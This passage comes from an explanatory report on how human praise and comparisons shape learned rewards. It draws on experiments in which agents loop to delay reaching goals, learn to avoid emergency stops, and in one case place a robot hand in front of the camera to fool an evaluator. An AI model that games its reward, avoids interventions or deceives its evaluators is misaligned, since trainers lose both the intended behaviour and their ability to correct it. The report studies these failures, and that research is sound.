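Researchers still have to correct for how learning methods treat endings. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes agents that an expert could halt with an emergency stop. The researchers fine-tuned an existing policy and set the new reward to zero throughout, so a stop carried no penalty of its own. But the agent learned to put avoiding stops ahead of everything else, because a stop cut off the other rewards it could have earned. It drifted away from the original policy, and its success rate collapsed.

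The fix was to treat a stop as an interruption. The run still halts, but the learner counts the estimated value of the next state as though the run had continued.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) reports a different error in agents that learn to reach goals in tasks where failure ends the run. These agents learn which future states tend to follow each action. The standard method doesn't account for the future states that a failure removes, so it overestimates the agent's prospects. Two corrections for this error improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks.

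Language models also have some control over when an episode ends. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a model ends its reply by producing a special marker, so the episode's length depends on the model's policy. Whether a longer reply receives more reward depends on how the developers score it.

### Which cases bear on human ratings

None of these loops came from a person giving too much praise. The bicycle, the soccer robot and the game scores show only that agents exploit loops that earn reward, whoever creates them. The Pong example is closer to chatbot training because the agent learned from comparisons, but a program made those comparisons. One of the few cases with a real human evaluator is a robot hand that *Specification Gaming Examples* credits to Christiano and colleagues. The hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping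 the object, which fooled the evaluator but involved no loop or delay.

The imitation experiments are the most relevant to positive skew. A reward formula that is always positive resembles a trainer who praises good moves warmly, praises poor ones faintly and never gives blame. Under that formula, agents stalled until time ran out, even though the discriminator could rank their moves. This supports the mechanism, but experiments with live human trainers are needed to show whether real people's ratings trigger it.

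| Case | Who set the reward | When it paid | Agent's control over length | Positive ratings from people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Researchers | Each step towards the goal | Could put off arriving | No |
| Soccer robot | Designers | Each touch of the ball | Could put off scoring | No |
| CoastRunners | The game's makers | Each target hit | Could put off finishing | No |
| Pong | A model trained on a program's comparisons | Every step | Could prolong a rally | No |
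| Imitation, always positive | A formula applied to a discriminator | Every step | Could continue until the time limit | No, though people gave demonstrations for the robot arm |
| Imitation, always negative | A formula applied to a discriminator | Never; every step cost something | Could end the episode early | No |
| Emergency stops | Researchers, who set the new reward to zero | Never; other rewards ended with a stop | Could avoid being stopped | No, only an expert's interventions |

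## How positive people's ratings are, and what people mean by them

In most experiments where researchers counted the ratings, people training an agent live gave more praise than blame. Knox and Stone collected the main figures, including those from an experiment Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal published in 2008, in which 18 people taught an agent a simulated cooking task. In the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 praised it more often than they blamed it. Over all of training, 69.8% of ratings were positive.

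Knox and Stone added two sets of their own, both from people who trained TAMER agents. In one, 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris, and in the other, 19 people taught a simulated car to rock back and forth between two hills until it reached the top of one. When they added up each person's praise and blame, 45 of the 46 totals were positive and the remaining one was zero.

A trainer can give more praise than blame without being lenient, because an agent that gets most things right deserves mostly praise. That explanation fits less well for eight of the Tetris trainers (30% of that group), who gave more praise than blame even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game and many averaged less than one. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) report the share as 17% in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, apparently because they divided by all 46 trainers, including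 those who taught the car.

Eggers and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which they controlled how well the robot performed. Fourteen people watched recorded clips of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target spot. They pressed one key to praise the robot and another to criticise it. Half of the clips showed clear failures, but people still gave more praise than blame. The average ratio of praise to blame was 1.71 when the robot had small eyes high on its face and 2.65 when it had large eyes that made it look cute, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.061). Some of the extra praise was deserved, because a failed clip can contain some good moves. But some people were clearly encouraging the robot as well as judging it, including one who remarked that it "is trying his best".

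All these people had agreed to give ratings, and in their grid experiments Knox and Stone excluded anyone who gave fewer than two ratings per hundred steps. Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to rate. Star ratings in online shops typically cluster at five stars, with a smaller cluster at one, partly because people buy things they expect to like and partly because buyers with lukewarm opinions seldom write reviews.

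Voting with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply is voluntary too, so the results depend on who votes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If one in ten users votes in both the satisfied and dissatisfied groups, the developer gets 90 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. If one in twenty satisfied users votes but half of the dissatisfied ones do, the developer gets 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. A developer therefore can't assume that the share of positive votes matches the share of satisfied users.

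### The dog on the garden path

An average rating shows how much praise people give, but whether an AI system can earn more reward by looping depends on which actions they praise. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk up the path and into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit each time he moves towards the house along the path. If Fido takes the biscuits as a sign that he is going the right way, he ends up in the house, but if he wants as many biscuits as possible, he should walk back down the path and earn them again.

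The researchers turned this into a task on a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and the house is in the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The correct route takes four moves: up, up, right, right. The dog can also walk a six-move lap through the garden and back to the start. The table shows how an imaginary strict trainer would rate this lap, giving +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one.

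| Move | Right or wrong | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | Right | +1 |
| Up the path | Right | +1 |
| Right, along the path | Right | +1 |
| Down, into the garden | Wrong | −1 |
| Down, still in the garden | Wrong | −1 |
| Left, out of the garden to the start | Right | +1 |
| Whole lap | | +2 |

The trainer has made no mistakes and has not been lenient. The dog earns a net reward for the lap because four of its moves are right and only two are wrong. Leaving the garden counts as a right move even when the dog should never have entered it.

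In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online rated each of the 24 possible moves on the grid once. They were told that a different dog made each move, so they had no history with any dog. They answered on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Their ratings were balanced, averaging −0.03. Yet the six moves of the lap earned an average total of +1.20.

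To check whether people thought a shock or a scolding would hurt a dog more than the numbers on the slider implied, the researchers asked them which sequences a dog would prefer to being left alone. For example, 32 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings if three praises followed. By each person's own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. When the researchers treated the ratings as plain numbers and set γ to 0.99, the count was 38.

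Positive skew is common, but a loop with net positive reward can arise without it. Subtracting the average rating from every move would not have removed this loop. The average was slightly below zero, so subtracting it would have raised the value of the lap from 1.20 to about 1.38.

The balance partly reflects the design of the experiment, which showed people every wrong move as well as every right one. If the same people had applied the same standards to a dog that already knew the way, they would have given almost nothing but praise. Some of the positive skew in other experiments may have arisen because agents improved and trainers responded accurately.

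People also differed in what they praised. The researchers found a group of 15 who mostly praised right moves and punished wrong ones, much like the strict trainer. Another 16 rated the tile the dog stepped onto. They praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so it could earn praise in both directions by going back and forth. Only five of the 16 had failed to mention the house when asked what the dog should learn, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. The remaining eight people fitted neither pattern. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues on the same data, identified only one person whose ratings would have suited a dog that wanted to maximise its rewards.

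Experiment 1b tested whether people used treats and shocks as incentives but words as information. One group of 40 could give shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, while another 40 could only praise or scold, at different strengths. In the first group, 36 people created a loop that yielded a net reward, compared with 35 in the second. The two groups showed no detectable difference in how they taught.

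### Praise fades but doesn't stop

A loop that earns rewards would matter less if people stopped praising each step once a dog had learned the route. In Experiment 2a, 37 people each taught one dog over eight short "game days". The trainers believed the dog was responding to them, but the researchers had fixed its progress in advance. It walked straight to the house on days six and seven, then walked the six-move loop on day eight.

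The lap still earned +0.67 on average. Ho and colleagues report in their conference paper that 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. People praised correct steps along the path less as the days went by, but on the last day those steps still earned about 0.65 each, more than the slider's value for ordinary praise.

Experiment 2b ran longer with another 41 people, and the dog walked to the house perfectly for seven days before it did the lap. The lap then received an average of +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.17 to +0.55, so a loop could easily still produce a positive total reward. Correct steps before the last one still received about 0.43 each. If a trainer gave that much for a step forward and only a mild −0.2 for a step back, the dog would gain 0.23 from every round trip.

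People may have praised the dog less over time because they were weaning it off rewards, as the conference paper suggests, or because they saw less point in telling it something it already knew. Either way, praise that fades over a week of perfect performance fades too late to deter a learner that finds the loop on its first day.

### Teaching a learner that goes after praise

The researchers chose the dogs' moves in the first two experiments, so the dogs couldn't exploit anyone. In Experiment 3, people taught programs that learned from their ratings. Four of the programs chose moves to maximise future praise. Two of these planned ahead with a map of the grid and two learned by trial and error, and one of each kind started with high estimates of the praise that untried moves would earn. The other two programs used ratings as evidence of which moves the trainer considered correct.

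The researchers ran the experiment three times, each time with 180 people divided among the six programs:

- In Experiment 3a, the program appeared as a dog and made a random move about a fifth of the time, which helps a program learn but makes its behaviour harder to interpret.
- In Experiment 3b, the dog made no random moves.
- In Experiment 3c, the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking mud onto a white carpet.

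Each person taught for ten game days of at most ten moves each. Tests with simulated trainers had shown that this was enough. One simulated trainer gave a large reward for entering the house, punished moves into the garden or backwards along the path, and gave nothing for ordinary progress. It eventually taught all six programs the whole route.

The human trainers taught every program to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting a program into the house when it treated praise as evidence than when it tried to maximise it. In Experiment 3a, they could not teach the full route to any of the four praise-maximising programs, which kept collecting praise on the path. They had less success with the planners, which were better at working out where the praise was, than with the programs that learned by trial and error.

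People did not cut their praise for steps along the way. In Experiment 3a, they gave as much praise to programs that exploited it as to programs that didn't, and slightly more to the planners than to the trial-and-error learners. In 3b, they gave the praise-maximising programs more praise than the others for steps close to the house. In 3c, the researchers detected no difference. This is good evidence that people don't quickly notice and end a loop on their own. It is weaker evidence that they never would, because each person gave at most 100 ratings and nobody told them how the learner was using the ratings. Knox and Stone's trainers, however, did give proportionally more blame to agents that looked further ahead.

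These experiments come close to a direct test of delayed completion. The trainers were real people, the learners could choose when to finish, and the praise kept some learners from finishing. But the learners were small programs on a nine-tile grid, shown as virtual dogs or a virtual child. The researchers did not test how people rate a learner presented as an AI system or a robot, and nothing in the task resembled a conversation.

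### Praise as payment or as information

Ho and colleagues conclude that people mostly use praise to tell a learner that it is doing the right thing, not as a reward for it to collect. A treat such as a biscuit can be either a signal or a reward, but the learner has to use it differently in each case.

A learner that treats praise as payment adds up what it expects to receive. One that treats praise as information asks which policy the trainer probably has in mind. Ho and colleagues write the second kind of learning as

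P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here π* is the policy the trainer wants, and h is the history of states s, actions a and ratings f. P(π*) is the learner's initial probability that the trainer wants that policy. Each further term is the probability that a trainer who wanted that policy would have given the corresponding rating.

Suppose Fido is next to the house and thinks going in and turning back are equally likely to be correct. He knows that his owner makes a mistake one time in ten. If she praises him for going in, the odds that going in is correct become 9 to 1. If she praises him for it again, they become 81 to 1. Further praise makes Fido more certain, but he has no reason to go back for it, because he treats praise as evidence rather than as a reward to collect, so the owner can praise every correct step without making the loop attractive.

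Adding ratings together can also count the same benefit several times. Say Fido takes three steps to reach one bowl of food, and his owner praises each step because it brings him closer. If her rating means "this move is worth making because of where it leads", each rating already includes the food, so a learner that adds all three counts the food three times. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) make a related distinction between reward, which a learner experiences at one moment, and value, which includes what an action leads to later. They argue that praise works best as information about value.

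Their argument also explains why a lesson can outlast the praise. They describe a toddler who keeps trying to open a box after her encouraging mother has left the room, and a writer who keeps his sentences short after his mentor has stopped reading his work. Someone who was working only for praise should lose interest once it stops. An assistant that filed receipts only for praise would need a thumbs-up for every receipt, whereas one that treated the thumbs-up as instruction could carry on without it.

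A learner that treats praise as information has to work out what the trainer is commenting on. The 16 people who praised any step onto the path gave no indication of which direction to walk, so a learner could dawdle even if it wasn't designed to maximize praise. The timing of praise can also mislead it. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work by Thomaz and Breazeal, which found that people sometimes gave praise in anticipation of a good action, whereas a learner would interpret it as referring to the previous one.

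Myopic learning (γ = 0) would also remove the incentive to walk a loop, but Knox and Stone point out that it forces the trainer to micromanage. The learner finds out which move to make in each place but not the goal, so it can't use the goal to find another route if the usual one is blocked.

The two uses of praise also overlap in ordinary life. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people probably use biscuits to mean "correct" and shocks to mean "wrong" because dogs like one and dislike the other. If the signals were arbitrary, either could mean "correct". Dogs and children are good at working for rewards, yet people manage to teach them. The researchers take this as a hint that dogs and children may recognise praise as a message, but their experiments tested only the teachers.

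Eggers and colleagues tried instead to correct for generous trainers. They changed TAMER so that it randomly turns some praise into blame if a person often praises actions that a separate task reward rates as poor. In a small test game where two-thirds of the ratings were positive, the changed version scored higher than the original, although its scores stayed below zero for all ten episodes. The method needs a task reward to check people's ratings against, and a designer with a reliable one could train the learner on it directly.

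### What a trainer means by silence

So far a missing rating has counted as zero, but many trainers withhold a rating to show that the behaviour was wrong. A dog trainer might do this by giving treats for good behaviour and ignoring everything else.

Loftin and colleagues studied this by having people train a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a field. Rats appeared from twelve directions, and people could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted the training sessions by whether the person rated more than half of the right moves and whether they rated more than half of the wrong ones. Some volunteers came from dog-training groups and others from a university. In later studies, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and sometimes replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow.

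| What the trainer usually did | Volunteer sessions | First three Mechanical Turk studies |
|---|---|---|
| Rated both right and wrong moves | 93 | 446 |
| Praised right moves and ignored wrong ones | 125 | 59 |
| Ignored right moves and punished wrong ones | 6 | 4 |
| Seldom rated anything | 3 | 10 |

Volunteers most often praised right moves and ignored wrong ones, doing so in 55% of sessions, compared with only 11% for paid workers. Experience with dogs probably explains part of the gap, since many dog trainers learn to avoid punishment. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience were more likely to use this approach. The cartoon's appearance made no significant difference. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions relied mainly on praise, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry, but the difference wasn't significant.

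The researchers describe each trainer with three probabilities: misjudging a move, staying silent after a move that seems right, and staying silent after one that seems wrong. The table below applies their formulas to trainers who misjudge one move in ten. Each trainer stays silent after 10% of the moves they usually rate and 90% of the moves they usually ignore.

| Trainer | Chance of silence after a right move | Chance of silence after a wrong move | What silence suggests |
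|---|---|---|---|
| Rates everything | 10% | 10% | Nothing |
| Mostly praises | 18% | 82% | The move was wrong |
| Mostly punishes | 82% | 18% | The move was right |

These habits can produce positive skew even when trainers aren't generous. If a learner gets half its moves right, a trainer who mostly praises will give nine positive ratings for every negative one, while a trainer who rates every move will give equal numbers of each. Both have the same opinion of the learner and make mistakes equally often. If the learner improves until 90% of its moves are right, the second trainer's ratings also become mostly positive, at 82%.

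A learner can use this information if it knows the trainer's habits or works them out. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues compared a learner that treated ratings as evidence with two that averaged them as numbers. The first, which drew no conclusions from silence, learned the correct response to all twelve directions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two. In a second study, with more dog trainers, a version that inferred what each person's silence meant succeeded in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence.

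These results support treating ratings as evidence, but they don't show whether doing so prevents loops. The dog's choice didn't affect where the next rat came from, so the dog couldn't return to an earlier situation to earn more praise.

Scoring silence as blame would not remove every loop either. Suppose Fido's owner praises right moves with +1 and ignores wrong ones. Going forward and back on the path earns him +1, and the lap through the garden earns +4. If a designer correctly interprets her silence as "wrong" and scores it as −1, going forward and back earns 0. The lap through the garden still earns +2, so a learner that adds up its ratings and looks far enough ahead would keep walking it.

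## Experiments in which human praise taught agents to avoid the goal

Knox and Stone ran a series of experiments on how far ahead an agent should look when people supply the reward. They kept the task and the feedback keys the same and changed the discount factor, which sets how much weight the agent gives to future reward. In tasks that ended at a goal, agents that gave more weight to future praise reached the goal less often.

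### TAMER: predicting the next rating

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER on the assumption that a trainer's "good" already takes a move's consequences into account. The agent therefore only has to learn which action the trainer would rate highest. At every step, TAMER does three things:

1. It collects any key presses since the last step and divides the credit for them among recent actions.
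2. It compares the rating with what its model predicted and moves the prediction a little closer to the rating.
3. It looks up the predicted rating for each action available now and takes the action with the highest one.

An action's share of the credit is the estimated probability that the trainer was reacting to it. In the grid experiments, the software treated all reaction delays between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds as equally likely. If a trainer pressed the praise key 0.2 seconds after a new move began, the new move got 20% of the credit and the previous move got 80%. In a simulated driving task, actions lasted only about 0.15 seconds and the assumed delay ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so the software split the credit for a single press among three or four actions.

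The 2009 version ignored silence, because the trainer might have looked away or stopped training. The later grid experiments updated the model at every step, so silence pulled predictions towards zero.

### VI-TAMER: planning with the same predictions

VI-TAMER keeps the first two steps and replaces the third with *value iteration*, a standard planning method. The program has a map that shows where each move leads. It gives every square s a value V(s), which starts at zero, and repeatedly applies the rule

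V(s) ← the highest value, over all moves a, of R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

Here R̂(s, a) is the predicted rating for making move a from square s, and s′ is the square where the robot ends up. The program updated all 30 squares of the grid about 40 times per move, so the robot's plan reflected new ratings within a few moves.

Suppose the robot is next to the goal. The model predicts +1 for entering the goal, −0.1 for stepping back and +0.6 for returning. TAMER enters the goal because +1 is the highest predicted rating. With the same predictions and γ = 0.99, VI-TAMER steps back, because stepping back and returning forever has a discounted total of about 24.8. At γ = 0, VI-TAMER would enter the goal, as TAMER does.

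Because VI-TAMER finds a nearly optimal plan for the current ratings, Knox and Stone could attribute differences between groups to what the agents were maximising rather than to how well they maximised it.

### A car that stopped reaching the hilltop

The first test reused the ratings of the 19 people who had taught TAMER agents to drive a car up one of two hills in the standard *mountain car* task. Knox and Stone made a fixed model of each person's ratings and used its predictions to train new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. These agents learned by trial and error, with a short look ahead, over 4,000 episodes of up to 400 steps each. The researchers scored the last 500 episodes.

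At γ = 1, all 19 trainers' models led to the worst possible score, with the car using up all 400 steps without reaching the top. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models had the same result. Yet with every model, the agent that failed at γ = 1 collected more predicted praise per episode than the agent trained at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

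The agents at γ = 1 performed well for a period that varied from one trainer's model to another, and then their performance collapsed quickly. Anyone who tested them early would have concluded that the training worked.

The result fits a loop that earns positive reward, but also a simpler explanation. If the model of a trainer's ratings predicted a positive rating almost everywhere, the agent would have earned reward by staying off the hilltop in any way, including by driving in a circuit. The ratings also came from people who had been teaching a myopic agent. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers adjust to the agent they are teaching, and someone watching a car go round in circles might have stopped praising it.

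### A robot that didn't reach the water

In the next experiment, people therefore trained agents that were already looking ahead. Knox and Stone randomly assigned online workers to VI-TAMER robots with one of five discount factors, and kept data from 42 workers. The robot had to find water in the 30-square grid, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Workers first steered the robot to the water three times, then had a practice session. The half whose robots ended up fastest would earn 25% more. Training stopped after the robot reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

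| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the water all five times | Reward models with a positive cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | No count available | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

The success counts in the table follow from the p-values that Knox and Stone report, which don't cover γ = 0.99. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 is also significant (p = 0.0325). There was no detectable difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 (p = 0.4444).

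Because the grid has a limited number of squares, the researchers could check each reward model for positive cycles exactly. Of the 42 models, 35 contained at least one. At γ = 1, the best plan under any of those 35 models would never reach the water. At γ = 0, all ten models contained a positive cycle, but all ten robots still reached the water every time.

These cycles appeared in models of people's ratings, which may differ slightly from the ratings themselves. The models generalised a little between neighbouring squares and included a constant term, so praise for one move could raise the predicted rating for moves the trainer had never rated.

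### Trainers who turned to blame

All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more praise than blame, as did five of the eight at γ = 0.7, but most of those at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave more blame. Knox and Stone had assigned the discount factors at random, so the trainers were probably responding to how the robots behaved and blaming them for ignoring the water. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly reacted to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

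A robot that wanders deserves more blame, which could explain part of the shift. But blame did not track only poor behaviour, because within each group, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than every robot that did. The ratio separating the successful robots from the unsuccessful ones also fell as γ rose, so trainers of more far-sighted robots had to be harsher to succeed.

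Harsh feedback acts here like a penalty for each step, because the agent could only end the episode and avoid further blame by reaching the water. A harsh trainer could therefore teach the shortest route without telling good moves from bad ones. The seven reward models with no positive cycle all came from people who gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of blame.

So people can partly correct the problem themselves, but few did in a session of about four minutes. At γ = 1, five of the seven models still had a positive cycle at the end of training, and only one trainer got the robot to the water all five times. Ho and colleagues found no comparable drop in praise, but their trainers could choose from only five fixed responses.

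A designer could correct for trainers' positive skew by converting every rating to a negative number. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every possible ending is a success, and they wanted the trainer to decide which endings were good.

### Making the goal lead back to the start

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone tried changing what the learner counted instead of what the trainer did. The robot still went back to the start when it reached the water, but the learner now treated this as one more move in a continuing task.

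This cancels the effect of a reward offset, but positive cycles can still exist. The agent now compares a loop that avoids the goal with the loop from the start to the goal and back. Which is better depends on how much reward each gives per step. The trainers from the earlier examples show the difference, if each also gives +1 for the final move into the goal.

| Trainer | Loop that avoids the goal | Reward per step in that loop | Reward per step if the agent keeps finishing |
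|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who praises steps forward and ignores steps back | Shuttling between start and middle | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fido's strict owner | The six-move lap through the garden | 0.33 | 1 |
| An owner who praises every step onto the path | Walking back and forth on the path | 1 | 1 |

The first two trainers would now succeed at any γ below 1. Every loop that avoids the goal includes a step away from it, which neither trainer praises, so no such loop can earn +1 on every move. The third trainer praises steps in both directions, so the agent has no reason to prefer finishing unless the final move earns extra reward.

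The experiment kept data from 107 trainers, with 20 to 23 at each discount factor (γ). Performance was similar at every γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 moves, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, 12 of 23 did, and the difference between 0.99 and 1 was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0574). A low score at γ = 1 is expected, because the undiscounted sum of rewards in an endless task can grow without limit.

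Robots with a higher ratio of praise to blame were also now more successful, rather than less, at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.99 and 1, the relationship was in the same direction but wasn't significant.

Comparing these results with the earlier experiment is a little risky. At γ = 0 the two versions are the same for the learner, yet fewer robots succeeded in the second version. The difference could be chance (p = 0.289), but Knox and Stone acknowledge that the second group of trainers may have been less able. If so, the comparison would understate how much the change helped.

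The change helped less in mountain car. When Knox and Stone reran the 19 fixed reward models with the hilltop leading back to a starting position, the cars did better at every γ of 0.3 or more, by 4.7 steps per episode at 0.3 and by 153.3 at 0.99. The best average score came at γ = 0.7, though its lead of 8.4 steps over γ = 0 could be due to chance. The cars still did badly at γ above 0.9. Unlike VI-TAMER, the learning method used here updated its estimates only for situations the car reached, which creates a separate problem when most ratings are positive.

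### A pit closer than the water

In the grid experiments described so far, only success could end an episode. Knox and Stone added a black pit that, like the water, sent the robot back to the start, but was closer to the start than the water was. Driving to an address has the same structure, because a crash can end the trip sooner than arriving does. Knox and Stone set γ to 0.99 and randomly assigned trainers to the episodic or continuing version, which makes this the cleanest comparison of the two versions.

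VI-TAMER robots were much more likely to reach the water ten times in the continuing version (p < 0.0001, groups of 15 and 16 trainers). They also reached it sooner the first time (p = 0.0128). Trainers in the episodic version could no longer rely on constant blame, because a robot trying to escape blame as fast as possible would head for the pit, much as Jena and colleagues' agent headed for the nearest door.

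The researchers also tested a weaker planner, which explored possible routes from the robot's current square instead of updating the whole grid. In the episodic version, it reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suspect this was because it was less likely to find the loops that earned positive reward. If so, a more capable planner can do worse at the trainer's task when it maximises the wrong thing, and a weak agent's success is little evidence that its ratings are safe for a stronger one to maximise.

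With the weaker planner, the continuing version had no clear advantage over the episodic one. The researchers had expected the pit to widen the gap between the two versions, but it didn't.

### How far the results reach

Ho and colleagues' praise-maximising learners also avoided the goal, so the main finding doesn't depend on one program or one laboratory. The size of the effect is much less certain, because some of Knox and Stone's groups had only seven people. In a group that small, a different result from one trainer would change the success rate by 14 percentage points.

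The grid also made planning unusually easy. VI-TAMER had a perfect map and only 30 squares to consider, so it could find a loop almost as soon as the ratings created one. An agent in a larger world might take much longer to find a loop, or never find one. But a larger world contains more possible loops, and it would be harder for a trainer to check them all.

Trainers had only two keys for giving feedback, and they didn't know what numbers the keys produced or that the robot might be adding them up. The instructions compared the job to training a dog, which may have encouraged people to praise every good step. Knox and Stone caution that a different interface, task or set of instructions might change the results qualitatively.

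The damage took the form of delay, often by repeating a circuit, and the experiments didn't test extended conversation.

### What myopic learning costs

Setting γ to 0 worked for all ten trainers in the first grid experiment, and it is simple because the agent only has to predict ratings. According to Knox and Stone, all earlier projects that trained agents on human reward had discounted the future more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning, apparently without anyone noticing the pattern. Those projects used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, whereas agents with a programmed reward rarely use a γ below 0.9.

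Knox and Stone ran two tests on the robots that had succeeded in the continuing version, to measure what a myopic agent loses by not learning the goal. In the first, they started each robot from each of ten squares that were not on the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten squares within 100 moves, and robots trained at lower discount factors reached it less often. Some of this difference may have arisen because robots with different discount factors explored different parts of the grid during training.

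In the second test, the researchers blocked the usual route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. Looking ahead helped the robots cope with a change their trainers had never rated them on, although more than half of those trained at 0.99 still failed.

A myopic agent also depends on its trainer to know which moves are good. Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER to play Tetris. By their third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines a game, while the methods that learned from the game's own score had barely started to improve. But most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. After thousands of games, some of the other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

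Adding a programmed reward can make up for some of this, if a designer can write a suitable one. In Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, two methods of combining such a reward with human ratings consistently did better than either alone.

Knox and Stone recommended that an agent learning a goal-based task from human reward either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing. For practical use at the time, they favoured myopic learning, because the continuing version had worked reliably only when the agent could plan across the whole grid.

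## When a reward is learned from comparisons or read as relative praise

Knox and Stone accepted people's ratings as given and changed how the agent used them. A designer could instead ask people for comparisons, which seem like a simple fix for positive skew because each one produces a loser as well as a winner.

### What a comparison can't reveal

Christiano and colleagues gave every step of a clip a learned reward and assumed that people usually choose the clip with the higher total. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first clip is

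1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It works much like the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices.

Suppose two clips of three steps each have total rewards of 2 and 1. The formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding 5 to every step raises the totals to 17 and 16, but the gap is still 1, so the chance is still 73%. A trainer's general goodwill therefore doesn't affect these comparisons.

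No number of comparisons between clips of equal length can identify the correct reward offset. Knox and colleagues point out that rewards of −1 and +1 per step predict exactly the same choices between such clips, although −1 makes it best to reach the goal quickly and +1 makes it best to avoid the goal forever. If the clips are only one step long, comparisons under this formula also can't determine the discount factor γ, which often decides whether a loop is worth more than finishing.

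The constant still has to be set somehow. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero and gave them a fixed spread, noting that the comparisons left the rewards' position "underdetermined". The resulting zero point may not be the right one. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each smooth square it crosses and 3 for each rough one, and crosses both equally often. Its average reward is −2 per square. Shifting the average to zero makes smooth squares worth +1 and rough ones −1. If γ is 1 and the robot can put off arriving, its best plan is now to keep moving around on smooth ground.

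That couldn't happen in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, because no behaviour could change the length of an episode. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixing the length is common partly because rewards learned this way do badly without it. Fixing the length doesn't prevent loops, as the endless Pong rallies showed, but people sometimes want a loop. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and do it again.

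### Comparing early endings with late ones

Comparisons can determine the constant if some clips end early. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step it takes and gains 10 for arriving. In one clip, it takes two steps and then arrives, for a total of 8. In the other, it takes one step, arrives and sits idle for the remaining step, for a total of 9. The formula predicts that 73% of people will choose the early arrival.

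Now suppose the learned rewards are 2 points too high for every step before the end, while the idle step stays at 0. The totals become 14 and 13, and the formula predicts that only 27% of people will choose the early arrival. In this case, comparing the prediction with people's actual choices can reveal the mistake.

Knox and colleagues tested this with 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who first learned the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move, not counting coins or roadblocks. The researchers then learned a reward from the comparisons and scored the resulting policy on a scale where 0 was as good as moving randomly and 1 was the best possible score.

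With all the comparisons, the policy was close to the best possible. When the researchers removed only the comparisons that contained early endings, the score fell to −12.7. Hitting a sheep loses just 50 points, so a score that low suggests the van kept losing points without ending its trip. The missing information about endings was enough to ruin the result, even though no one had been generous with praise.

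The remedy assumes that the time after an ending is worth nothing. Knox and colleagues doubt that people always assume this, because finishing one task may free the agent to start another. Someone who thinks of the next delivery while comparing two clips may value an early arrival more than the van's score for this delivery implies.

### Choosing by rewards or by decisions

So far the formula has assumed that people choose the clip with the higher *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues propose that people look instead at *regret*, meaning how much the decisions in the clip gave up compared with the best possible ones. If every move has a certain outcome,

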